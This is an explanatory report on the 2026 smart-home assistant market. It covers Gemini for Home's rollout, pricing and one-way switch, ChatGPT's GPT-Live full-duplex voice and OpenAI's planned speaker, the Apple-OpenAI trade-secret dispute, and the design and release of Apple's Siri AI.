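Google also found it hard to replace its old assistant without breaking existing features. Anish Kattukaran (2025), the chief product officer for Google Home and Nest, told users in October 2025 that Gemini supported all of Google Assistant's actions. Yet the March 2026 release notes list fixes for snoozing alarms and setting recurring ones. In November 2025, Kattukaran had cited an alarm requested for 5pm but set for 5am as an example of an error worth reporting. Six months later, Google announced a fix for mix-ups between am and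 pm.

### Cameras and automations

Gemini for Home differs most from Google Assistant in how it handles cameras. An ordinary smart camera sends an alert such as "person detected", while an alert from Gemini can describe a postal worker leaving a package on the porch and walking away. Users can also ask whether they left the car door open or when the dog went outside, and get a daily summary called Home Brief. At first, users could ask only about past events, but since March 2026 Gemini has also been able to check live video, for example to see whether the bins are out.

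Gemini for Home can search past video by voice only if the camera has written event descriptions turned on, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. This suggests that Gemini searches the descriptions instead of analyzing the footage again. If so, a mistake in a description will produce a wrong answer later. The Gadgeteer's *Google Assistant Is Being Retired on Your Speakers* noted that the review site Wirecutter found hallucinations in the camera features.

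In November, Google added off-camera sounds, such as barking or breaking glass, to the descriptions (Kellen, 2026, *Google Home Rolls Out Huge Fall 2026 Update*). Users can therefore search for a noise even if the camera didn't capture its cause.

Gemini can also create automations, which are standing instructions such as locking the front door at sunset. Users describe what they want, and the Google Home app writes the automation. Since 27 May, events on camera have also been able to start automations. Google's examples include a raccoon near the bin and a named family member getting out of a car. A camera with a language model may be able to tell a raccoon from a cat, which a motion sensor can't do. Google advises users to describe only things the camera can clearly see.

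The models in *SMH-Bench* were weak at handling standing rules. Google's Help me create feature lets people check and edit an automation before saving it, a useful safeguard because any mistake in the automation will recur every day.

### From early access to a deadline

Google announced Gemini for Home in August 2025 and began offering its camera features that October in six English-speaking countries, including the United States, Canada and Britain. Early access to the voice assistant began in the United States on 28 October. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Rolls Out Early Access To Gemini For Home Voice Assistant* (2025) quoted Google's plan to add more countries in 2026. The assistant was available only in the United States until mid-December, when Google was starting to extend it to Canada, according to Android Authority's *Curious to try Gemini for Home but can't get it* (2025).

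Google opened Gemini for Home to all of Canada and added Canadian French on 17 March, then expanded to 16 more countries on 7 April and to Germany on 2 June. By late May, all existing users in the supported countries could opt in, except those in homes with a Google Workspace account, which is meant for organisations, or a supervised child's account.

The Google Home Speaker went on sale on 25 June for $99.99. It is Google's first speaker designed for Gemini, and it has a light ring that shows when it is listening and a switch that mutes the microphone. Two of them can provide surround sound with a Google TV Streamer, which plugs into a television. Amazon later charged the same price for its new Echo Dot.

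Few existing customers need the new speaker, however, because Gemini for Home works on every speaker and display Google has made since 2016. Amazon excludes several early Echo models from Alexa+, so people with old hardware generally do better with Google. Gemini Live works on fewer of Google's devices. *Your old Google Home device is getting Gemini Live* (Morgan, 2026) reported that Google extended it to some first-generation devices in July, but the original Google Home and the larger Home Max still can't run it. According to *Google sees Apple coming and is bringing new features* (Hall, 2026), Google was preparing wider improvements in October for its older speakers, which had previously received only security updates and bug fixes.

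| Gemini for Home voice assistant | 4 February 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Early access, by invitation | Early access, open to most users in supported countries |
| Countries | United States, with access spreading to Canada | 20 |
| Languages | English | 10 |
| Google Home Speaker | Announced | On sale since 25 June |
| End of Google Assistant on home devices | No date | 2 August 2027 |

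*Google Home and Gemini Get 19+ Changes in Fresh Update* (Kellen, 2026) reprinted Google's notes of 25 November, which still carry the heading "Gemini for Home (Early Access)". *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home* (Grush, 2026) described the product the same way on 3 December. By then the label mainly meant that Google was still changing the product and fixing basic faults, not that it was hard to get. For example, the November notes include a fix for Gemini losing track of which lights "turn them back on" referred to.

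Google will nevertheless retire Google Assistant on home devices on 2 August 2027, according to *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (Schenck, 2026). That gives Google about eight months from early December 2026 to make Gemini for Home good enough for people who never chose it.

### What is free and what costs extra

Google sells the advanced features through a subscription called Google Home Premium. Google listed these prices in its American store in September 2026:

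| | No subscription | Standard | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Free | $10 a month or $100 a year | $20 a month or $200 a year |
| Ordinary requests and Continued Conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini Live | No | Yes | Yes |
| Creating automations by describing them | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stored video of camera events | Not part of the free assistant | 30 days | 60 days, plus 10 days of continuous video on some cameras |
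| AI camera descriptions, video search and Home Brief | No | No | Yes |

The free assistant controls devices, plays music, sets timers, manages calendars and lists, and answers general questions. Simple questions in the Google Home app, such as which lights are on, are also free. According to Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features*, the app's search and control functions are free, but Help me create requires a subscription.

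Google is much cheaper for a household without Prime. Its new assistant is free on a speaker the household already owns, while Alexa+ on an Echo requires Prime or the separate plan. With Gemini Live, Google's assistant costs $100 a year, which is still less than the $139 for Prime, though Prime also includes delivery and films. Existing Prime members pay nothing extra for Alexa+ but would pay $100 a year for Gemini Live.

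Like Amazon, Google put its new assistant into a subscription that many customers already had. Home Premium is the new name for Nest Aware, which mainly stored camera recordings. Google automatically moved Nest Aware customers to the Standard plan and Nest Aware Plus customers to Advanced. Someone who had paid $10 a month to store video could therefore use Gemini Live without signing up for anything else.

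Google also includes the Standard plan in Google AI Pro, its subscription for people who want more from the Gemini chatbot, and the Advanced plan in the more expensive AI Ultra. AI Pro cost $20 a month when Google began bundling the plans in October 2025. Its subscribers already pay for an AI assistant, which makes them a natural audience for Gemini Live, but they are a narrower group than people who want fast delivery.

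To encourage new subscriptions, Google (2026) offered buyers of the Home Speaker six months of the Standard plan, worth $60 at the monthly rate. The offer ended on 30 September and excluded existing subscribers.

This arrangement gives Google a more direct way than Amazon to cover the cost of running its models. Suppose each household costs Google $2 a month, as assumed earlier for Alexa+. One annual Standard subscription would then pay for about four households, so Google could break even if roughly one in four subscribed. The real proportion would need to be higher because Google also has to store subscribers' video. Amazon would need each household to make extra purchases or keep its Prime membership, and both are harder to attribute to an assistant than a subscription fee.

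### A switch that a household cannot reverse

Once a home moves to Gemini for Home, it can't return to Google Assistant. All compatible devices switch at the same time, so a household can't try Gemini on one compatible speaker while keeping Google Assistant on another. Devices added later also switch, as do speakers that aren't yet compatible once they become so.

According to Kattukaran, the switch applies to one home at a time, though Grush described it as applying to an account. Someone who manages two houses in the app can upgrade only one. The Gadgeteer reported that some users had got Google Assistant back by creating a new home in the app and moving their devices into it. Google has not approved this method, and it will be of little use after August 2027.

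Amazon upgraded some Prime members to Alexa+ without asking, but they could go back with a voice command. Google has asked users before upgrading them to Gemini for Home, but those who accept can't switch back, and from August users won't be able to refuse. Amazon's approach is better for someone who is curious but unsure, while Google's has so far been better for someone who doesn't want their speaker's assistant changed.

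Alexa+ is tied to an Amazon account, so couples with separate accounts may each need to upgrade. Google upgrades the whole home at once, which avoids that problem but lets one person change the assistant for everyone. Everyone in the home also has to use the same Gemini voice, chosen from ten options.

Google says speakers from other manufacturers can run most features except Gemini Live, but Grush found the upgrade inconsistent. After he switched his home, his JBL display stayed on Google Assistant. It could still control his devices but failed to understand other requests more often than before. His Lenovo display had not upgraded either, though other owners had received the update, and one cheap smart plug stopped working. He advised people with Sonos speakers to wait because the switch can break Sonos's own commands.

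A home with both old and new Echo devices can also end up with two assistants, but Amazon lets customers switch every device back to the original Alexa, an option Google doesn't offer.

The announcement of the August deadline annoyed some Google users. Walker (2026) reported in *Poll* that several Android Authority readers would not consider Gemini as a replacement. In a reader poll in Grush's article, about eight of the 29 people who had voted were already preparing to leave for another platform, and six intended to switch to Gemini. This sample is far too small to show what Google's customers as a whole will do, and contented customers have less reason to vote. Keverenge noted that some users had begun to like Gemini more as it got faster.

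### Google's information against Amazon's shop

When it launched Gemini for Home, Google (2025) described a strategy that combined the AI, a redesigned app, new devices and a subscription. It also planned to work with other manufacturers to offer cheaper or different hardware. For example, Walmart's onn cameras can use Gemini's descriptions. Google doesn't need to sell every camera itself, because buyers may later pay for Home Premium.

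Google's advantage in search matters most for questions about the outside world. Gemini can set an alarm for the start of a football match because it can look up the time. Since November, people with a supported smart display have been able to tap a button to see which websites an answer came from. Alexa+ can also answer such questions, so Google's lead depends more on the accuracy of its answers than on any feature Amazon lacks.

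Google also develops its own Gemini models, which Apple uses in the new Siri. Google can design a model and its home assistant together, whereas Amazon combines its Nova models with Anthropic's Claude. Google's approach should make improvements easier to coordinate, but it didn't prevent a year of faults with alarms and follow-up requests.

Google has an advantage over Amazon on phones because it owns Android. In November 2026 it introduced digital home keys for Android, which let people open compatible smart locks by tapping their phone or, with suitable hardware, by walking up to the door. People can also control their homes from the Gemini app. On most phones, Alexa+ is available only as an app that the owner has to install and open. Google's advantage in cameras is less exclusive, because Amazon owns Ring and lets Alexa+ search Ring recordings.

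Amazon has already sold a huge number of Alexa devices and Prime memberships. Prime members are a ready audience for the full version of Alexa+, while most Google households have to decide separately to pay for Gemini Live.

The clearest difference between the two is in shopping. A Google camera can recognise an Amazon delivery and turn on the porch light, but Alexa+ can also identify what is in the parcel and reorder it. Google's list of free features covers calendars, reminders and shopping lists, but not buying the items or booking a table. One of Google's suggested requests is "Remind me to make a brunch reservation one month before Mother's Day", whereas Amazon wants Alexa+ to make the reservation itself.

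## How does ChatGPT's voice mode compete without a speaker of its own?

People can use ChatGPT Voice on phones and computers they already own by opening the ChatGPT app or website and tapping the Voice button. The free plan includes speech, whereas the free version of Alexa+ on Amazon's website and app is a text chat. But without a speaker in the room, users can't call out to ChatGPT from across the kitchen.

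OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reported that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT using "features like Voice and Dictation". Dictation turns speech into typed text, so the total includes people who only dictate occasional messages and never hold a spoken conversation. OpenAI gave no figure for Voice alone. Amazon's "tens of millions" for Alexa+ was not a weekly count, so the two numbers don't show which assistant people talk to more.

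### From a chain of models to full duplex

OpenAI has built ChatGPT Voice three times. In the original version, one model turned the user's speech into text, a large language model wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. Each step had to finish before the next could start, so answers came slowly. The transcript also left out tone, so the language model received the same words for a worried "I'm fine" and a cheerful one. In December 2025, Amazon's engineers described a similar transcription step in Alexa+.

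The second version, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single model that took in sound and produced sound. It replied faster and could pick up on tone, but it couldn't begin its reply until a turn detector, a small program that listened for silence, signaled that the user had finished. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explained in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* why this never worked well. If the signal comes too soon, the assistant cuts the user off, and if it comes too late, the assistant seems slow. Someone who says "I need flour, eggs and..." and then looks in the fridge will probably be interrupted. A longer wait would fix that but delay every other reply.

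GPT-Live, which OpenAI released on 8 July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning that it can listen and speak at the same time. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool, without a turn detector to decide when it may speak. If a user who is cooking stops to look in the fridge, it can stay silent or say "mhmm". If it then suggests a recipe with nuts, the user can say "no nuts" while it is still talking, and it can change course. It can also translate live.

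Other developers had built full-duplex speech models before OpenAI. The French laboratory Kyutai released one called Moshi in 2024, and Nvidia published a model based on it in January 2026, according to DeepLearning.AI's *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. OpenAI combined the technique with a strong reasoning model and released the combination to a mass audience.

### How GPT-Live passes on harder questions

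A model that has to react in a fraction of a second can't also spend half a minute reasoning, so OpenAI gave the two jobs to separate models. GPT-Live handles the conversation and passes questions that need a web search or careful thought to a stronger model, which at launch was GPT-5.5. If a user asks which of two trains will get them to a wedding on time, GPT-Live can say that it is checking, chat about what to wear, and give the answer when the other model has found it. Alexa+ also sometimes runs a small and a large model together, but both work on the same command to save time.

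Uberti and Malkani's team kept the audio separate from everything else, so a slow search doesn't make the voice stutter. The system also prepares the stronger model as soon as a conversation starts, so it doesn't have to load when the user asks the first hard question. When a conversation grows too long for the voice model to process, the system starts a second copy of that model with a shortened history, runs both side by side and switches over without a pause.

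Full-duplex speech made it harder for ChatGPT to show a simple written transcript, because overlapping voices don't divide easily into separate messages. ChatGPT's safety and analytics software is also designed for separate messages. A server therefore has to work out who is speaking and for how long. It treats the newest message as provisional until it is clear whose turn it is, and a quick "okay" from the assistant doesn't necessarily get its own line.

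Before the release, OpenAI sent a growing share of real voice sessions to both the old system and the new one, while users heard only the old one. This exposed faults that short tests had missed. Long conversations used up memory, for instance, and people far from OpenAI's servers had longer delays.

### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI asked people to compare GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. They judged how natural each felt and how well it handled turns and interruptions, and said which they preferred overall. DeepLearning.AI reported that they preferred the full model, GPT-Live-1, to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time, and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini 69.2% of the time.

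The gains on difficult questions were much larger. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% and the older mode 45.3%. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the scores were 75.2% and 0.7%. Most of this improvement probably comes from GPT-5.5, because GPT-Live passes difficult questions to it. Even so, the scores suggest that people who speak to ChatGPT no longer have to accept much weaker answers than people who type. However, the scores come from the highest reasoning setting, which is also the slowest.

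In all these launch tests, OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with its own previous product, not with Alexa+ or Gemini Live. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* noted that OpenAI published no measurements of response time.

OpenAI released more results in September, when it opened the model to outside developers. *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reported that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than OpenAI's earlier developer model, GPT-Realtime-2.1, on Full Duplex Bench, which tests pauses, turn-taking and interruptions. With GPT-6 Astra as the background model, GPT-Live-1 also ranked first on Tau3, a test of spoken customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies. Another test checked how the model reacts to background speech and to remarks meant for someone else, both common in a family kitchen. None of these tests measured how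 accurately an assistant carries out smart-home commands, such as turning on a particular lamp.

The language-learning company Speak found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted its students almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems did. OpenAI chose which customers to quote, but the result makes sense because people practising a foreign language often pause to look for a word.

### Free and paid versions

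Free users get GPT-Live-1 mini, and subscribers to the Go, Plus and Pro plans get GPT-Live-1 at no extra charge. At launch, the mini model could call only Instant, the fast version of GPT-5.5, as its background model. Subscribers could also choose Medium or High, which let the background model spend longer on an answer. A free user could have a fluid conversation but might get a weaker answer to a hard question.

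OpenAI's developer price gives a rough idea of what this kind of conversation costs. Developers pay $0.05 a minute for the voice model and a separate charge for the model behind it. For the voice model alone, a ten-second command costs about 0.8 cents, so a household that gives 20 commands a day would run up about $5 a month. A half-hour chat every evening would cost $45 a month. OpenAI's own costs may be much lower than its prices, but long conversations clearly cost more to offer for free than short requests such as setting a timer.

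OpenAI also gets its voice technology into other companies' products by selling them the model. Yelp uses GPT-Live-1 in Yelp Host, which answers restaurants' phones and takes reservations and food orders, so a diner might speak to an OpenAI model without opening ChatGPT. Apple has also built ChatGPT into its software.

### Updates since the launch

In July, OpenAI added voice control to the ChatGPT desktop app, which lets people operate their computer and direct AI agents by speaking. A larger update followed on 23 September. *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways* (Hall, 2026) reported that Voice could now use the three GPT-6 models and plugins, including those for email, calendars and Slack, the workplace messaging service. Voice also gained access to ChatGPT Work, an agent that carries out longer tasks in the cloud.

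Of these changes, the plugins matter most for competition with Alexa+. Plugins didn't work in Voice before September, which Hall called "a big disconnect". Alexa+ could already manage calendars and send emails during early access in 2025, so OpenAI was catching up with Amazon in this area.

### What ChatGPT Voice lacks in a home

Someone with dough on their hands can ask an Echo to set a timer, but they have to find their phone and open Voice before they can ask ChatGPT. Even a few seconds is too long for a task as small as turning off a light, which may be why an assistant that is better at conversation doesn't automatically replace a speaker.

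ChatGPT Voice also has no announced built-in control of lights or locks. OpenAI's launch post mentions neither, and the plugins that Hall described are for communication and office work. A developer could connect lights indirectly by pairing GPT-Live-1 with a model that calls outside tools, which could include light switches. OpenAI also launched agents called Dots on 29 September, which have their own web browser and can connect to over 4,000 apps, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices*. A Dot might be able to operate a lamp through the lamp manufacturer's website. Alexa+ would be much simpler to use for this because it already has a list of the lamps in the house.

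ChatGPT's voice mode is also weak at serving a shared household. OpenAI made GPT-Live better at focusing on the user's voice when other people are talking nearby. That helps on a noisy train, but a kitchen assistant has to take requests from everyone and identify whose calendar to check. OpenAI's family controls, which include letting parents decide whether their teenager may use Voice, work through linked accounts rather than a shared device.

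| | 4 February 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How ChatGPT Voice converses | In turns | Listens while it speaks |
| Email and calendar plugins in ChatGPT Voice | No | Yes |
| Control of lights and locks in ChatGPT Voice | Not built in | None announced by OpenAI |
| Control of lights and locks in Alexa+ | Yes | Yes |
| Where people can speak to Alexa+ without Prime or a paid plan | Nowhere | Compatible Fire TV devices |

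When Alexa+ opened to everyone in the United States, ChatGPT Voice was behind it in carrying out everyday tasks. ChatGPT Voice has since improved with email and calendars, and it handles speech in a more advanced way than the one Amazon's engineers described. But most of OpenAI's improvements help a person working, studying or chatting alone. ChatGPT Voice was little closer in December than in February to replacing an Echo for a family that wants to say "turn everything off" at bedtime.

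### The speaker OpenAI is planning

OpenAI plans to sell its own hardware. In 2025 it bought io, a company founded by former Apple design chief Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in January 2026 that the company would unveil its device in the second half of the year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive*).

More official information comes from a trademark suit that the audio company iyO brought over the name "io". OpenAI said in a filing that the device would not reach customers before the end of February 2027 and that it had not yet made any packaging, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026). OpenAI had originally aimed for the end of 2026. The device will not carry the io brand, and Tang Tan, now OpenAI's hardware chief, stated that it would be neither an in-ear device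 nor a wearable, according to heise's *OpenAI's AI gadget will arrive in 2027*.

Unnamed sources have described OpenAI's device as a smart speaker. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relayed a February report by The Information that OpenAI was developing a speaker with a camera, which would go on sale in early 2027, as well as a smart lamp and possibly glasses. In July, Bloomberg's sources added that the speaker would have no screen and would control appliances, play media and respond to messages. They said it would learn about its owner from material such as personal emails, and that parts of it would move by themselves to give the impression that it was alive.

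In August, Bloomberg described OpenAI's planned speaker as a metal doughnut about the size of a hockey puck, with a battery for carrying it between rooms and lights to show when it is listening. The reported price has risen. MacRumors' overview of OpenAI's devices gave $200 to $300, while TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) cited Bloomberg's later figure of $300 to $400. Telecompaper's *OpenAI prepares 'donut' size AI speaker for launch in 2027* (2026) attributed the price of over $300 to "people familiar with the matter".

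The higher price is the better guess because it is more recent, and Bloomberg was still reporting a figure above $300 in mid-October. OpenAI's speaker would cost twice as much as the new Echo Dot or Google's Home Speaker at $200, and four times as much at $400. OpenAI would have to sell it as more than a way to control lights, or lose money on each one, as Amazon did for years with the Echo.

With a speaker like this, users wouldn't have to find a phone. Sharing it would be harder, because a device that draws on one person's emails has to detect who else is in the room before it reads anything aloud.

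### Apple's trade-secret suit

On 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, Tan and the engineer Chang Liu, accusing them of stealing trade secrets to help OpenAI enter the hardware business. Apple (2026) wrote in its complaint that it had found "a pattern of theft" by former employees now at OpenAI. Liu had left Apple in January after eight years. Apple also alleged that OpenAI had asked job candidates about secret projects and wanted them to bring prototypes to interviews. It further accused OpenAI of misleading one of its manufacturing partners into using a confidential technique for finishing metal, the speaker's likely material, by suggesting that Apple had approved it.

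More than 400 former Apple employees have joined OpenAI, according to MacRumors' overview. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley told Reuters (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026) that hiring them was legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if they had taken confidential documents and the company was using them.

OpenAI denied the accusations. OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) includes messages in which former colleagues asked Liu for files and technical details after Liu had left Apple. The messages support OpenAI's argument that Apple's own staff kept some of the contact going, but they aren't evidence against the claims about job interviews or the manufacturing partner. OpenAI also complained that Apple had never raised its specific allegations before suing. However, emails OpenAI published show that an Apple lawyer wrote in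 February about former employees keeping confidential information, so OpenAI had some warning of the general complaint.

On 3 August, Apple asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which would stop OpenAI from using the disputed information before the trial. At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant one, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was less willing to order an inspection of every device that might hold Apple's secrets, calling that a "huge ask".

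OpenAI then agreed voluntarily not to use the information. MacDailyNews' *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI will also make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices and that Davila can enforce the agreement. OpenAI did not admit taking anything. Hours before the hearing, it had made a similar accusation against Apple, alleging that an employee who returned to Apple after about six months at OpenAI had sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts and shown OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple replied that it had found no evidence of this.

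In July, MacRumors (2026) warned that an injunction could prevent OpenAI from releasing any hardware. The October agreement restricts only the use of particular information, not the sale of a speaker. It could still cause delays if OpenAI has to change a component or a manufacturing step to comply. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman argued that the suit was already slowing the work by making suppliers wary and discouraging Apple engineers from applying for jobs.

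The trial will not begin until July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026). If OpenAI keeps to the early 2027 date that Bloomberg and The Information reported, the speaker will go on sale months before a court decides whether Apple's trade secrets went into it.

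## How late was Apple's new Siri, and what did it deliver?

Apple released Siri AI with iOS 27, its new iPhone software, on 14 September 2026. That was about 27 months after Apple promised many of the same features, in June 2024, and seven months after Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States. Siri AI can search a person's messages and emails, answer questions about what is on the screen and carry out tasks in apps. In early December, Apple's home speakers still needed test software to run Siri AI.

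### From the first promise to the release

Apple first presented a more personal Siri in June 2024 at WWDC, its yearly developer conference. It advertised the new features that year, but they weren't ready when the iPhone 16 went on sale, and in March 2025 Apple postponed them. Customers sued over the advertising, and Apple settled the class action for $250 million in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* (2026).

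Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software engineering, said in interviews in June 2025 that Apple had a first version working when it announced the features. The company spent months improving it, but the design never became reliable enough to release, so Apple moved to a second one. Mike Rockwell, who leads the Siri team, later told reporters that Apple "tore [Siri] to the ground" and rebuilt it (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*).

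This explanation is believable, since Amazon also struggled to add a language model to an assistant people already relied on. But it doesn't explain why Apple advertised the features before knowing they would work.

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement. In their joint statement (Google, 2026), Apple called Google's technology "the most capable foundation" for its own AI models and promised a more personalised Siri that year. The Next Web put the reported price at about $1 billion a year and concluded that Apple couldn't have built a competitive model alone in time.

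Apple unveiled Siri AI on 8 June 2026. Tim Cook, then chief executive, admitted at the event that Apple Intelligence, the company's name for its AI features, had "not yet delivered on everything we promised". The public release followed in September, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026).

Amazon was about as slow as Apple. It demonstrated an LLM-based Alexa in September 2023 and opened Alexa+ to all Americans more than 28 months later. Apple's delay did more damage because people had bought phones that Apple advertised with the missing features, while Amazon had promised only a free preview.

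### How Siri AI handles a request

Apple has described the parts of Siri AI that an iPhone request like "Text Priya the address of that Thai place Sam recommended" would need, though it has not given this exact example.

A model on the phone first turns the speech into text. Software that Apple calls the System Orchestrator then works out what else the request needs. To find Sam's recommendation, it can search the Spotlight index, a catalogue of the messages, emails, photos and other personal content on the phone. Federighi called this a semantic index, which means it can match by meaning as well as by exact words. It might find Sam's message even if Sam named the restaurant and praised the noodles but never wrote "Thai".

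If Sam didn't include the address, Siri can look it up through Apple's World Knowledge Service, which supplies current information. The orchestrator sends the text using the App Toolbox, a collection of actions that apps make available to Siri. The toolbox resembles Amazon's "experts," the groups of commands that Alexa+ chooses from. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* reproduces Federighi's description of these components.

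Siri can also use what is on the screen. In an example from Apple (2026), a user receives a text about a potluck, asks Siri what to bring and then has it add a recipe to the Notes app. The user doesn't need to copy the message or explain the event.

Alexa+ relies on a customer's Amazon history and on what the family tells it, while Siri can search years of messages on a phone without anyone preparing them. However, Siri can search content in another company's app only if the developer has connected the app to Spotlight. It can therefore find a hotel confirmation in Apple's Mail, but may not find the same booking in a travel app.

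People can start Siri by speaking, pressing the side button or swiping down from the top of the iPhone's screen. In the Camera app, they can point the phone at a restaurant bill and split it with friends, or at a plate of food and ask about its nutrition. When Siri drafts an email, it can imitate how the user normally writes to the recipient, for example by using short bullet points for a manager.

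Apple also added a separate Siri app, where people can return to earlier conversations and continue them on another Apple device. Federighi told Tom's Guide that the team had debated how to let people find old chats and decided that an app on the home screen was the most natural way.

### The models on the phone and on servers

Apple listed five models in a technical post published with the announcement. AFM stands for Apple Foundation Model. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size.

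| Model | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | Basic model, with 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's more powerful devices | More expressive voices and better dictation, with 20 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple chips | Most requests that are too hard for the device |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple chips | Creates and edits images |
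| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Servers with Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning and tasks that require several tools |

The orchestrator determines whether the phone can answer a request alone or needs a server. All the servers belong to Private Cloud Compute, which Apple designed to process requests without storing them.

The 20-billion-parameter model is unusually large for a phone, which normally has to hold a whole model in its working memory. Apple instead keeps the full model in flash storage, where the phone also stores photos and apps, and loads only the parts that suit each request. Between 1 and 4 billion parameters are active at a time. Many large models switch parts for every token, but reading from flash is too slow for that. Apple's model selects parts when it first processes the request and changes them only occasionally while writing the answer.

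Apple asked people to compare the new models with those from 2025. They preferred AFM 3 Core on 45.6% of text prompts and its predecessor on 23.3%. They preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7% of prompts and the old server model on 8.7%. Overall satisfaction was about 10% higher again with Cloud Pro. These results show that Apple's models improved a great deal in a year, but they don't compare Apple with Amazon, Google or OpenAI. They also measure only the quality of answers, which is one part of what makes an assistant useful.

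Running models on the phone also saves Apple money, because it uses the customer's battery instead of Apple's servers. Apple limits daily use of some features that need its larger server models. Most subscribers to iCloud+, Apple's paid storage service, get higher limits.

### Does Siri run on Gemini?

News reports conflicted on how much Siri AI relied on Google's technology. The Next Web wrote that it ran on a custom Gemini model with about 1.2 trillion parameters. MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain ‘none’ of Google’s Gemini Assistant* (2026) emphasised how little of Google's product Apple used.

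When Federighi said "none", he was talking about Google's finished products. Siri doesn't contain the Gemini app or its code, use Google Search as its source of knowledge, or send requests to the models that Google offers its own customers. His statement doesn't rule out a model that Google helped to make only for Apple.

Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said that Apple had trained four of the five models on proprietary data and "refined [them] using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Training one model on another's outputs is known as distillation. Once trained, these four models answer users' questions without Gemini.

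The fifth model, Cloud Pro, has a less clear connection to Gemini. Subramanya did not include it among the models refined with Gemini's outputs and said only that its quality was similar to that of Google's best models. In January, Apple and Google said that the next Apple models would be "based on" Gemini, but in June Apple used the vaguer phrase "custom-built in collaboration with Google" for the whole family. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* refers to "the technologies behind" Gemini. Apple has not said whether Cloud Pro began as a copy of a Gemini model, and it hasn't published the model's size.

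Siri therefore runs on Apple's versions of models that Google helped to build, and does not use the public Gemini service. The reported 1.2-trillion-parameter model could be Cloud Pro, but then The Next Web's description would be right only for the hardest requests. The Next Web's later article, *Apple's real AI story isn't Siri*, was more accurate in describing the models as Apple's and much of the infrastructure as Google's.

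Apple still depends on Google in several ways. It trained its models on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and Cloud Pro runs in Google's data centres, though Apple controls the software there. If the agreement ended, Siri would still work on people's phones, but Apple would need another way to run Cloud Pro and new help with later models. Amazon has a similar arrangement with Anthropic, whose Claude answers some Alexa+ requests directly.

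### Who could use it in September

Even after the long delay, Apple released Siri AI as a beta, meaning it was still being tested, with a waiting list. Limits on phones, languages and countries excluded many more people.

Siri AI runs on the iPhone 15 Pro, the iPhone 15 Pro Max and every model from the iPhone 16 onwards, but not on the standard iPhone 15. It also works on Macs and iPads with an M1 chip or later, the iPad mini with an A17 Pro chip, the Vision Pro headset and recent Apple Watches with a compatible iPhone nearby. In June, the only phones Apple listed as supporting the more expressive voices were the iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and iPhone 17 Pro Max.

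Siri AI understood only English at first. Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* reported that Apple planned to add those languages in October.

Apple didn't release Siri AI in China, where it was still dealing with regulators. In the European Union, it offered the assistant on Macs and the Vision Pro but not on iPhones, iPads or watches. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology companies to make room for competitors, and says regulators rejected all its proposals for supporting other companies' assistants safely. This is Apple's account, and Apple has an interest in the dispute because the law could require it to give competitors some of the access to the iPhone that Siri has.

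The phone requirement affected competition in the United States because many Americans could not use Siri's improvements until they replaced their iPhones. The regional limits did not affect it.

### What changed by December

On 26 October, Apple announced that Siri AI was available in more languages. French speakers in Montreal could now use it on an iPhone, but those in Paris could still use it only on a Mac or a Vision Pro, unless Apple had reached an agreement with the EU.

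Apple released iOS 27.2 the same day. The update lets Siri recall earlier conversations, so a user can ask for the name of a restaurant it recommended the week before, according to MacRumors' *Apple Unveils All-New Siri App Across iOS 27 and macOS Golden Gate*. Alexa+ had been able to remember personal details since its launch.

### Apple in the home

Apple announced three new home products on 13 October: a smart display, a small speaker and a television box. Herrera (2026), in *Apple’s new home devices are a bet on its upgraded Siri*, emphasised how much they depended on Siri. People can use an iPhone without talking to it, but a speaker with a poor assistant is useful for little besides music.

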